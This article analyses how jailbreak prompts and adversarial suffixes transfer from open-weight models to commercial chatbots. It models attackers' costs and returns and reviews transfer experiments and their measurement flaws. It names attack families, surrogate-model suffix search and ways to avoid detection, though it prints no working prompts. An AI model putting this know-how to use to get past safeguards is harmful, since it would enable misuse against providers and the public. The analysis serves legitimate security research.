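# Transfer of adversarial prompts between AI models and what it adds to an attacker's returns

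## What it means for an adversarial prompt to transfer

An adversarial prompt is text that someone writes or computes to make an AI language model produce what its developer trained it to withhold. The prompt transfers when it also works on a model other than the one its maker used to develop it. An attacker can therefore build a prompt in private, on a model running on their own hardware, then try it on a commercial chatbot. How useful the private work is to the attacker depends on how often such prompts work on the chatbot.

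### Refusals and two ways round them

Language models are trained on a huge amount of text, some of which explains things developers don't want the models to explain to strangers. Developers therefore train the models further, most commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For years, developers wanted models to flatly refuse openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's announcement *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how earlier ChatGPT models learned to either comply in full or refuse, depending on the prompt. In the technical paper of the same name, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such training can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has instead rewarded the most helpful answer its safety policy allows.

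Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them, and they put separate filters around the finished product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this layering defence in depth in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report. It matters for transfer because a prompt that works on an unfiltered model on someone's own computer may still have to get past the product's filters.

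A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Two kinds recur in research on transfer. An adversarial suffix is a short, usually nonsensical string that an automated search finds and the attacker adds to a request. A jailbreak strategy is a reusable way of rewording or framing a request in ordinary language or code. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) lists role-play and personas, translation into languages with little training data, and typographical encodings.

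People can adapt a strategy much more easily than a suffix. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and rewrote most of them before testing. They reasoned that providers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying mechanism still works when the prompt is reworded. Nobody can explain how a typical suffix works, so its maker can only reuse the string itself.

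### Why attackers want a source model

There are too many possible suffixes to find an effective one by blind guessing. The standard search methods use the model's gradient, which estimates how small changes to the input would change the probability of a compliant answer. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to the output. Withholding the parameters protects the product and also preserves control, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, anyone can use and modify a downloadable model without its developer's oversight. Customers of a closed model see only its output, and the provider can inspect every prompt they send. An outsider trying to compute an adversarial suffix for such a model therefore has no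 access to its gradient and cannot work in private.

An attacker can develop the prompt on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and inspect, and then use the finished prompt on the target model. The model used for development is called the source model or surrogate. Angell and colleagues describe this route from an open-weight surrogate to a closed system. The surrogate can be a capable model, since in late 2025 Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

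Jailbreak strategies don't require gradients, so anyone can type one directly into the target, and some automated methods refine a prompt by querying the target repeatedly. Testing these prompts on a source model first keeps the attempts secret and makes retries free, which is useful but not essential. A gradient-based suffix aimed at a closed model has to rely on transfer, because the attacker can't access that model's gradients.

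Researchers studied transfer in image classifiers before they studied it in chatbots. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing, in 2013, that an altered input which fools one image classifier is likely to fool another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offers an early explanation, which is that networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights and so make similar mistakes. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer on handwritten digits. When two neural networks were trained on separate parts of the data, at least 49% of the altered images that fooled one also fooled the other. For logistic regression models, which are simpler, the figure was more than 94%. Transfer also depended on the kind of model the images came from, with a neural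 network misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of them. The same team used 800 queries to train a substitute for each commercial classifier it attacked, and caused error rates of 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a range of transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on source, target and data.

### Other requests, other models, whole domains

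*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of transfer. Intra-model transfer means that a suffix optimised for one request also works for other requests on the same model, and inter-model transfer means that it works on another model. Some suffixes in the study worked on other requests even though they failed on the one they were optimised for.

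Universality, which concerns the range of requests a jailbreak works on, is a separate property from transfer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets detailed harmful information for the vast majority of queries in one domain, such as chemical weapons. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once, because a harmful project takes many questions and a universal jailbreak keeps getting them answered. Timm and colleagues use a numerical cut-off, a success rate above 75% in at least one domain. None of these definitions requires the jailbreak to work on a second model. The two properties are easy to confuse because the 2023 paper that made adversarial suffixes famous has both "universal" and "transferable" in its title, with "universal" meaning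 across requests.

An invented example shows how far the three can differ. Suppose an attacker develops prompts A, B and C on a source model, all for the same request. The attacker then tries each prompt on three models, with that request and nine others from the same domain.

| Prompt | Source model | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | original works, 8 of 9 others | original works, 2 of 9 others | original fails, 0 of 9 others |
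| B | original works, 2 of 9 others | original works, 1 of 9 others | original works, 0 of 9 others |
| C | original works, 5 of 9 others | original fails, 1 of 9 others | original fails, 0 of 9 others |

Transfer across requests on the source model is 15 out of 27, or 56%. Transfer across models, counting only the original request, is two out of three prompts for target 1 and one out of three for target 2. With a 75% cut-off, the only universal jailbreak is prompt A on the source model. Prompt A gets answers to nine out of ten requests there, but only three out of ten on target 1. Prompt B works on every model for the original request but gets answers to almost nothing else. It would serve an attacker who needs one answer, but an attacker who needs help with a long technical process has no usable prompt for either target.

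### Attack success rate and transfer rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which a judge (a person or, more often, another program) decides that the attack produced a harmful answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name is misleading because papers usually count requests, not attacks. If forty-nine attempts at a request fail and the fiftieth works, the request can be counted as a success.

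The transfer rate sets a condition first:

transfer rate = attacks that succeed on both models ÷ attacks that succeed on the source model

In the table, the attack success rate on target 1 is 6 out of 30, or 20%. The transfer rate to target 1 is 67% if an "attack" means a prompt with its original request. If it means any pairing of prompt and request, the transfer rate is 6 out of 18, or 33%, assuming that the six successes on target 1 are among the 18 pairs that worked on the source model.

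Papernot and colleagues could mostly ignore the distinction between attack success rate and transfer rate, because they tuned their altered images until nearly all of them fooled the source model. Suffixes often fail on their own source model. If 40 of 100 suffixes work on the source, and 10 of those and no others work on the target, the target's attack success rate is 10% and the transfer rate is 25%. Transfer also depends on direction. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model from Meta, to Alibaba's Qwen than from Qwen to Llama.

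Some apparent transfer to a lax model comes from requests it would have answered anyway. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak to Vicuna, an older open-weight chatbot. One of their three judges, a language model, counted 24% of the answers as harmful. Ball and colleagues guard against this by leaving out of their transfer maps any request that a model answers without a suffix.

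### One answer or ten

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and comply with it on the next. Angell and colleagues sample ten answers to every prompt and have a judge score each from 0 to 1. They measure a jailbreak's strength by the average score and its success by the highest.

Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer 60% of the time on the source model and 10% of the time on the target. A single sampled answer from the target will look safe nine times in ten. Averaging ten answers gives a score near 0.1, which accurately reflects a weak attack. Counting the prompt as successful if any of the ten answers is harmful gives a success 65% of the time, because K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. By the same measure, the prompt almost always succeeds on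 the source model, so the sixfold gap between the two models shrinks to a ratio of about 1.5. A study that samples the source once and the target ten times will overstate transfer even more.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two methods different numbers of tries. One method scored 89% with 392 answers per request, while a suffix attack scored 31% with one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sampled plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each on Llama 2 at a very high randomness setting, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 31% for single answers to the same requests. Under best-of-many scoring, a prompt shows transfer only if its success rate beats that of plain requests sampled the same number of times, but papers often report only a single-answer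 baseline.

Best-of-ten is still a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry freely, but the single-answer figure is more realistic for one who risks losing an account with each attempt.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

An image classifier's mistake is easy to spot because the label is wrong, but judging whether an attack on a chatbot worked requires reading the answer. The simplest method searches for stock phrases of apology or refusal and counts any answer without them as a success, even gibberish. Nguyen and colleagues attacked three open-weight models by translating requests into low-resource languages. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

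A lenient judge distorts measured transfer more than it distorts measured success on the source model. Chouldechova and colleagues express the measured rate as the true success rate times the share of successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly passes. Consider a hypothetical judge that catches 95% of successes and passes 30% of failures. If an attack truly works 80% of the time on the source model, the measured rate is 82%, an error small enough to miss. If the same attack truly works 5% of the time on the target, the measured rate is 33%. The error grows with the share of failures, and a prompt that transfers poorly mostly fails. Suffix attacks may be especially prone to this error, since Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that nonsensical strings provoke more of the confused answers that judges mistake for compliance.

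Some judges are better, such as the one used by Ball and colleagues, which had 98.65% agreement with human readers. But using a language model as the judge does not guarantee accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that six evaluators differ substantially in how often they agree with human labels, even when they share an underlying model. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), which covers attacks spread over several turns of conversation, requiring three judges to agree reduced reported success most for attacks originally scored by permissive yes-or-no judges.

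No standard discount can correct the lenient figures, because a judge that is more lenient on one attack may be stricter on another. A trained classifier that Nguyen and colleagues tested gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7% and a science-fiction framing zero, while their language-model judge gave the same two attacks 2.7% and 37.3%. Even a judge with good overall accuracy can distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other because it overcounts failures in the first and undercounts them in the second.

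## How transfer changes an attacker's expected return

An attacker who develops a jailbreak on an open-weight model does that work only once. Trying the finished prompt on another target takes very little effort, so a prompt that usually fails can still be worth having if there are enough targets. Software makers are in a similar position. Anderson's 2001 essay on the economics of computer security, *Why Information Security is Hard*, points out that the first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies very little.

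Unless they come from a named study, the figures in the worked examples are illustrations, not measurements.

### The payoff formula

Take a prompt that already works on the source model, and suppose the attacker tries it once on each of n targets. Write tᵢ for the transfer rate to target i, vᵢ for what a success there is worth to the attacker, F for the fixed cost of developing the prompt and c for the cost of one try. Then:

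expected net return = (t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₙvₙ) − F − nc

The part in brackets averages the gain over both failures and successes. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, requires this averaging for any attack made for money, and also counts the cost of finding suitable victims and of turning access into cash. For a jailbreak, c covers the usage fee, the time spent checking the answer and the risk of losing the account.

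The return multiplier compares this gain with the gain from attacking a single target directly. If the direct attack succeeds with probability p and its target is worth v₀, then:

return multiplier = (t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₙvₙ) ÷ (p × v₀)

Suppose there are 20 equally valuable targets and the transfer rate to each is 15%. The attacker can expect 20 × 0.15 = 3 successes. A direct attack on one target that works 75% of the time gives 0.75 expected successes, so transfer gives 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 times as many.

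A 15% rate is within the range that experiments have produced. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, computed suffixes on a very small Qwen model, where they worked for 99% of harmful requests, and got harmful answers to 15% of the requests from a larger, newer Qwen. Because nearly everything worked on the source, the attack success rate and the transfer rate almost coincide. (The paper's methods section names a different source model, on which suffixes worked for only 52% of requests. With that source, the transfer rate could be as high as 29%.)

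The multiplier leaves out costs, so it is a poor guide to profit. If each success is worth $100, F is $20 and c is $1, the transferred prompt brings in $300 and costs $40, for a net return of $260. If the direct attack costs $60 on average, it nets $15. The multiplier is 4, but the net returns differ by a factor of about 17. If F rises to $400, the multiplier is still 4, but the attacker expects to lose $120 on the transferred prompt.

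The multiplier also overstates the benefit of working offline, because a prompt found by attacking a commercial model directly may transfer too. Suppose the direct attacker, after succeeding, tries the same prompt on the other 19 targets and it works on 15% of them. The expected number of successes is 0.75 × (1 + 19 × 0.15), or about 2.9, nearly the same as for the prompt developed offline. Most of the fourfold gain in this example therefore comes from reusing the prompt. Developing it offline adds only what it saves in money and exposure.

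An attacker can choose one target carefully instead of reusing a prompt on many. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people, and so needs victims whose value is well above average and visible from outside. With a multiplier of 4, a direct attack on one target brings in as much as the transferred prompt only if that target is worth four times as much as each of the prompt's 20 targets.

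### When offline work pays for itself

Now suppose the attacker wants one success on one particular target. Each candidate prompt costs F to develop offline and c to try, and candidates succeed independently at rate t. The expected number of candidates, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − t)N, because the attacker always uses one and, with probability 1 − t, is back at the start. That gives N = 1/t, so:

expected cost of a success = (F + c) ÷ t

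With the same numbers, this is $21 ÷ 0.15, or $140. Offline work saves money only if searching on the target would cost more than $140.

If one in 80 untested candidates works on the target and each try again costs $1, a success by direct search costs $80 on average. An attacker interested in only this target would therefore spend less per success by skipping the offline work, unless the transfer rate exceeded 21 ÷ 80, or about 26%. The direct attack in the earlier example is this same search, abandoned after 110 failures. It succeeds about 75% of the time and costs $60 on average.

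With n equal targets, the cost per expected success is (F/n + c) ÷ t, which falls from $73 for two targets to about $13 for 20. Herley calls an attack scalable when doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. Here, going from 20 targets to 40 raises the total cost from $40 to $60, and the smaller c is relative to F, the closer the attack comes to meeting that definition. Attackers of ordinary software seem to concentrate on a few reusable tools. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) reports that, for most types of software, the top 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of attacks on a million internet users.

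The break-even rule takes a more revealing form when the same candidates could go straight to the target, as jailbreak strategies can. Let b be the success rate of an untested candidate. Direct search costs c/b per success, so offline work pays when:

F < c × (t/b − 1)

In the example, a prompt that has worked on the source is 12 times as likely to work on the target as an untested one, so finding one is worth up to $11 to the attacker. If success on the source doesn't change the chance of success on the target, t equals b and offline work can never save money. A gradient-based suffix can't be found by searching directly on a closed model, so its maker has to compare it with other kinds of attack.

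Testing is a large part of the cost of direct search. Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak on a commercial model by multiplying the price of an attempt, the number of attempts per candidate and the number of candidates needed to find one that succeeds. Their attacker gives each candidate eight quick tests and runs the remaining 95 only on those that pass. If a tenth of candidates pass, that averages 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103. An attacker can also use a source model to screen candidates in the same way.

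Timm and colleagues also correct for similarity between candidates. Ten working prompts that rely on the same trick are closer to one discovery than to ten, and an attacker drawing candidates at random will take longer to find that trick than to find any one of ten unrelated tricks. Similarity can also make the simple rule inaccurate. If a batch of offline candidates shares a trick that the target resists, they will all fail, and (F + c)/t will understate what the attacker has to spend.

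Averaging across targets causes a similar error. Suppose the transfer rate is 5% to one target and 25% to another, and the attacker needs a success on each. The average rate of 15% suggests about seven candidates per target, but the attacker should expect to need 20 for the first and four for the second, an average of 12. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) makes the same point about layered defences. An attacker who learns as they go makes an average of 98 failed attempts against two layers that each fail 2% of the time, and 131 against layers that fail 1% and 3% of the time.

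Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the effort needed to break in. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models the same way, measuring effort in units of computation. They argue that attackers choose methods by return on investment, and that developers should aim to make attacks take enough effort to deter realistic attackers, without expecting perfect robustness. Their experiment also suggests that more offline computation helps an attacker only up to a point. Success on the target rose over the first few steps of the suffix search and then levelled off, so further search raised F without raising t.

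Defences can raise the work factor without making offline development less attractive relative to direct search. If a filter stops nine out of ten prompts that would otherwise work, whatever their origin, the cost of a success rises from $140 to $1,400 offline and from $80 to $800 by direct search, so direct search is still the better choice. Account bans add more to the cost of direct search because it involves many more tries. If every try carries a 5% risk of losing an account worth $40, the cost per try, c, rises from $1 to $3. A success then costs $240 by direct search and about $153 offline. Banning suspicious accounts therefore makes both routes more expensive, but it also gives attackers a reason to move their experiments to a model the provider can't monitor.

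### When targets fall together

Whether the targets' responses are related doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it changes almost everything else about the outcome. The table shows a case with 20 targets, where the prompt has a 15% chance of working on each.

| How the 20 outcomes are related | Expected successes | At least one falls | All 20 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 96% | about 3 in 10¹⁷ |
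| Four independent groups of five, each group falling or holding as one | 3 | 48% | 0.05% |
| All move together | 3 | 15% | 15% |

The first row comes from 1 − 0.85²⁰ and 0.15²⁰. The middle row is probably the most realistic for commercial products, since many of them run on a few underlying models. Twenty chatbots built on four models are closer to four targets than to 20 until their owners add their own filters.

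The relevant column depends on what the attacker wants. Someone after a single piece of information gains nothing from a second success, so the sum in the payoff formula overstates their return. Their return is the value of one answer multiplied by the chance that at least one target gives it. The multiplier then drops from 4 to about 1.3 if the outcomes are independent, and to 0.2 if the prompt works on either all the targets or none, which makes one direct attack five times as good. In the fully correlated case, the other 19 tries waste money after the first refusal, and the attacker would do better to develop a different prompt.

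*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, takes the "at least one" view. It predicts that an attacker refused by one model will try several others, and concludes that the whole field's security depends greatly on its weakest models. This is a good reason to worry about uneven safeguards, but it isn't specific to transfer, because an attacker who knows which model is weakest can start with it and may not need a prompt that works on any other.

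For someone who gains separately from every target, such as a fraudster attacking many companies' assistants, the expected return is the same in all three rows, but the risk is very different. With independent outcomes, the attacker can count on a few successes but will almost never get all 20. With full correlation, they usually get nothing, but 15% of the time the attack works on every target. An insurer or regulator has good reason to fear full correlation more, even though the average damage is the same.

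Correlation between attempts also limits what an attacker can achieve through volume. Lohn observes that the attempts in a large automated attack on a given target today typically all fail or all succeed, because they repeat one technique. Lohn then considers what would happen if AI made every attempt different. If an attempt must get past n defences and each defence fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N. With three defences that each fail a tenth of the time, the chance that at least one of 1,000 varied attempts gets through is 63%. A fourth defence of the same quality cuts that to under 10%. The attacker would need about ten times as many attempts to compensate, which is why Lohn concludes that a few extra layers can offset enormous growth in the number of attacks.

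That conclusion weakens if the attacker can learn which layer stopped each attempt. In Lohn's model, an attacker who keeps every gain needs an average of only 27 failures to defeat the first three defences, whereas independent guesses would take about 1,000 attempts. Working offline is a disadvantage here, because an attacker can learn something about how refusal training fails from a bare open-weight model, but nothing about the filters around a particular commercial product.

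### Secrecy and patching

The simple formula has no term for secrecy, which may be the main reason to work offline. Password guessing is a close comparison. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, notes that a six-digit PIN can be enough when a website locks the account after repeated wrong guesses. Strong passwords matter only when the attacker can guess offline, where no lockout applies. An open-weight model similarly lets a jailbreaker fail repeatedly without being locked out, but the results are less reliable. An attacker with a stolen password file knows when a guess is right, whereas a prompt that succeeds on the source model works on the target only with probability t.

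Every failed attempt on the target can attract attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that probing a commercial model for harmful output breaks the developer's usage policies, and that even well-meaning researchers have no reliable protection. Lohn models detection as a fixed risk on each attempt. Direct search took an average of 80 attempts in the earlier example, and if the risk is 5% per attempt, the chance of making that many unnoticed is under 2%. The offline route needs about seven attempts on the target, and the chance of making those unnoticed is 70%.

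Each time an attacker uses the prompt, they risk exposing it. Herley points out that attacks on large numbers of people are easy to see, which draws in both defenders and rival attackers. Suppose the attacker tries the prompt on 20 targets in turn, and each try carries a 10% chance that somebody notices and every provider blocks it. The attacker then reaches 8.8 targets on average, and the return multiplier falls from 4 to about 1.8. Trying all 20 at once would avoid most of that loss, so fast patching gives attackers a reason to try many targets at once.

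The example assumes that providers share what they find. Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* studies the similar problem of thieves using one vulnerability against many organisations that have installed the same system. It concludes that organisations can protect themselves better by helping to protect each other. A provider that keeps a jailbreak report to itself protects its own model but leaves other providers' models exposed. Sharing the exact text of a jailbreak may not be enough, though, because attackers can reword it.

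An unused prompt is much less likely to be patched than a used one. Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds far more but probably misses that one. Anderson puts the chance of finding it at 10%, though the stated rates imply 1%. If jailbreaks are that numerous, a developer's own testing will rarely remove the particular prompt an attacker is holding in reserve. However, Anderson notes that a single fix may remove a whole class of bugs. A change in training or a new filter that defeats every role-play prompt would also defeat stockpiled ones the developer had never seen.

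### What a target offers beyond the open model

More fundamentally, the payoff formula leaves out what an attacker can get from an open-weight model alone. The attacker can often strip the model's safeguards and give it the harmful request directly. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* measures what this releases by comparing safety-trained models with helpful-only versions. The value of a success on a target, vᵢ, should therefore be the value of the target's answer minus the value of what the attacker could get from the open-weight model.

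An unguarded open model can eliminate the attacker's profit if its answer is worth nearly as much as the target's. Suppose the target's answer is worth $100 and the open model's is worth $80. Each success then adds only $20, and the net return from 20 targets falls from $260 to $20. If the open model's answer is worth $90, the attacker loses $10. The multiplier is 4 in all three cases, because the lower value also applies to the direct attack and cancels out.

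The benefit of transfer should be measured against the best open model the attacker can run, which may not be the source model. Suffix searches take less compute on small models, and Ehghaghi and colleagues used a source model with only half a billion parameters. An attacker might well prefer answers from the study's target model, which had eight billion. But that target, which stood in for a closed system, is also an open-weight model, so a real attacker could have downloaded it and removed its safeguards.

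A closed model is worth attacking for information only if it can do something open models can't. That advantage is temporary if open-weight models stay less than a year behind, but it may still matter a lot for the hardest tasks, where a small difference in ability can decide whether a project works. The advantage also shrinks if jailbreaking makes the model's answers worse.

Access is a more durable advantage. A company's assistant may be able to read its email, query its customer records or make payments, and an outsider can't get that access from a downloaded model, however capable the model becomes. Access also fits the payoff formula better than information does, because the gains from repeated successes add up. An attacker who succeeds against 20 companies can reach 20 different sets of records, whereas 20 explanations of the same procedure are worth little more than one.

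Jailbreak tests rarely measure how much a target model adds to what an attacker can already get elsewhere. Timm and colleagues had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, answer each of their harmful requests ten times. They turned the compliant answers into a checklist of harmful details. To count as a success, a commercial model's answer had to contain at least half of those details and pass two other checks. The test can show that a commercial model's safeguards have failed, but everything on the checklist came from a model that anyone can download. Timm and colleagues did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so the results leave open whether a commercial model would have been worth the extra effort.

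## Experiments that move suffixes from one model to another

The payoff formula includes a transfer rate for each target. Researchers report success rates from zero to 87% when they try suffixes from open-weight models on commercial ones. Some of that spread reflects differences between models, but a lot of it comes from how the researchers picked and scored the suffixes.

### The 2023 results

The best-known experiment is by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They computed each suffix on 25 harmful requests at once. Two runs used two sizes of Vicuna as source models and produced one suffix each. A third run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot. They attached the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent these to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and two Anthropic models, Claude 2 and an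 earlier one that the paper labels Claude 1. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
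| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

(The paper's text has higher figures for the last row, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which don't match its own table.)

The suffixes clearly transferred. A suffix computed on the smaller Vicuna alone worked for 98% of new requests on that model. If the suffixes in the table did about as well on the models they were computed on, the table's attack success rates are close to transfer rates.

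The benefit of extra source models is harder to judge. Adding Guanaco seems to have helped on Claude 1, where success rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, but success on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. The comparison is between the better of two suffixes and a single suffix, and one run isn't enough to distinguish the effect of the extra models from chance.

Joining all three suffixes into one long string raised success on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but more than halved it on PaLM 2. GPT-4 more often failed to parse the longer input and returned a request for clarification. Trying the suffixes separately worked better on every target. If the suffixes had succeeded independently of one another, the three GPT-4 rates in the table would have combined to 65%. Trying all four reached only 46.9%, so they tended to succeed on the same requests.

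Extra attempts raise the PaLM 2 figure. Zou and colleagues took one answer per prompt from the GPT and Claude models, with randomness turned off, but sampled eight from PaLM 2 and counted a success if any was harmful. With four suffixes, PaLM 2 could give up to 32 answers per request.

Claude 2 was the exception, as the attack succeeded on only 2.1% of requests, or about eight of 388. Claude 1 resisted the attack no better than GPT-4 did. The researchers also needed more than a suffix to get the Claude 2 answer shown in the paper, and first drew the model into a word game that replaced key terms in the request. They suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

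### Thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the same kind of suffix on 13 open-weight models, most with about seven billion parameters. They took three of the 2023 paper's combinations of source models and computed three suffixes for each, allowing up to 24 hours per search. They used Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to flag harmful text, to judge the answers. For each combination, they reported the average increase in success rate over the plain request across the three suffixes.

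Six of the 13 models had gone through preference training for safety, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. On three of these, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-beta, the average rise was zero. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no such training.

Meade and colleagues then used the preference-trained models as sources, in nine combinations, and again found no consistent transfer. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the two sizes of Llama 2. These results are weak evidence against transfer, because many of the suffixes barely worked on their own source. Those computed on Llama-2-13B raised its success rate by an average of only four percentage points. A suffix that fails on its source shows how hard the search is, but almost nothing about whether a working suffix would transfer. The Vicuna suffixes are better evidence, since Vicuna is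 easy to attack directly and its suffixes still didn't work on Llama-2-7B.

The paper contrasts preference training with plain fine-tuning, in which a model learns to refuse by imitating example answers. To test the difference, Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 on answers from its finished chat version. The copy gave harmful answers to an average of only 0.2% of plain requests across five sets of requests. Yet a suffix search run directly on the copy succeeded within its first few steps, while the original was much harder to attack. Suffixes from other models also transferred more often to fine-tuned models. Meade and colleagues conclude that a model can easily learn to refuse plain requests without becoming robust to attack.

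That conclusion seems right, but preference training can't be the whole explanation for poor transfer. Suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 in both studies even though it had preference training, and OpenChat-3.5 resisted the Vicuna suffixes without having had any. The six preference-trained models also come from only three families, whose developers may have differed in how much effort they put into safety generally.

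### How far the two studies conflict

Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict the 2023 ones. Using phrase matching, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They reject the belief that suffixes transfer universally. They call transfer inconsistent if suffixes from one source combination fail on most other models, and the search unreliable if most runs don't produce a good suffix.

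Differences in reporting account for part of the gap. The 2023 table gives the better of two suffixes, or counts a success if any of four works, while Meade and colleagues average over three. They show how much this can matter by repeating the 2023 paper's direct attack on Llama-2-7B. Their best suffix worked for 59.7% of new requests, but the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. Zou and colleagues had reported 84%. On Vicuna-7B, the best was 93.3% and the average 75.8%. Each suffix was tested only on its source model, so these figures don't measure transfer, but the results of any study that transfers only its best suffix depend on the same luck.

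The experiments also judged success differently. Zou and colleagues define a success as a reasonable attempt at the request, which they say may take human judgement to recognise. Meade and colleagues say the 2023 scoring method was phrase matching. Phrase matching can inflate success rates. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a single suffix succeeded on 21 of its 22 training requests (95.5%) by phrase matching, but on 10 (45.5%) by the judge from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

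The choice of requests probably doesn't explain the lower rates. Meade and colleagues measured transfer on the same 25 requests used to compute the suffixes, which should, if anything, raise the rates.

The choice of targets matters. Zou and colleagues had tested only one of the three preference-trained families in the 2024 study, Llama 2. They report success near 100% on several other open models, but one of these, Pythia-12B, complied almost as often when simply told to begin by agreeing. So the two studies are mostly compatible. An attacker would probably have succeeded by computing several suffixes and trying them all on GPT-3.5, but failed by trying a single suffix on Llama 2.

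### Newer searches, older targets

Later work has improved the method of searching for suffixes more than it has updated the target models. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, used a faster method called exponentiated gradient descent, which adjusts every position in the suffix at once. They computed suffixes on Llama 2 or Vicuna and tried them on other models with 200 requests, 50 from each of four benchmarks. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models both rated the answer harmful.

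Suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded on 21.0% of requests to GPT-3.5, and suffixes from Vicuna on 20.0%. The rates were highest on Mistral, an open-weight model, at 47.0% for suffixes from Llama 2 and 49.0% for those from Vicuna. These figures can't be read as transfer rates, because they include requests for which the attack had failed on the source model. The method worked on Llama 2 itself for at most 20.5% of requests, so such requests must account for more than half of the successes on Mistral with Llama 2 suffixes. Mistral may have answered many of the requests without a suffix, but the transfer results don't include a success rate for that case.

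The Llama 2 result is more informative because the model is very strict with plain requests, which drew no harmful answers in any of Meade and colleagues' five request sets. Suffixes from Vicuna nevertheless worked on it for 16.5% of Biswas and colleagues' requests, not far below the 20.5% for a direct attack. Meade and colleagues had found no transfer from Vicuna to Llama 2. The two studies used different search methods, requests and judges, so it's unclear which of these made the difference. Meade and colleagues also gave Llama 2 its standard system message, which tells it to avoid harmful content and may have made it harder to attack.

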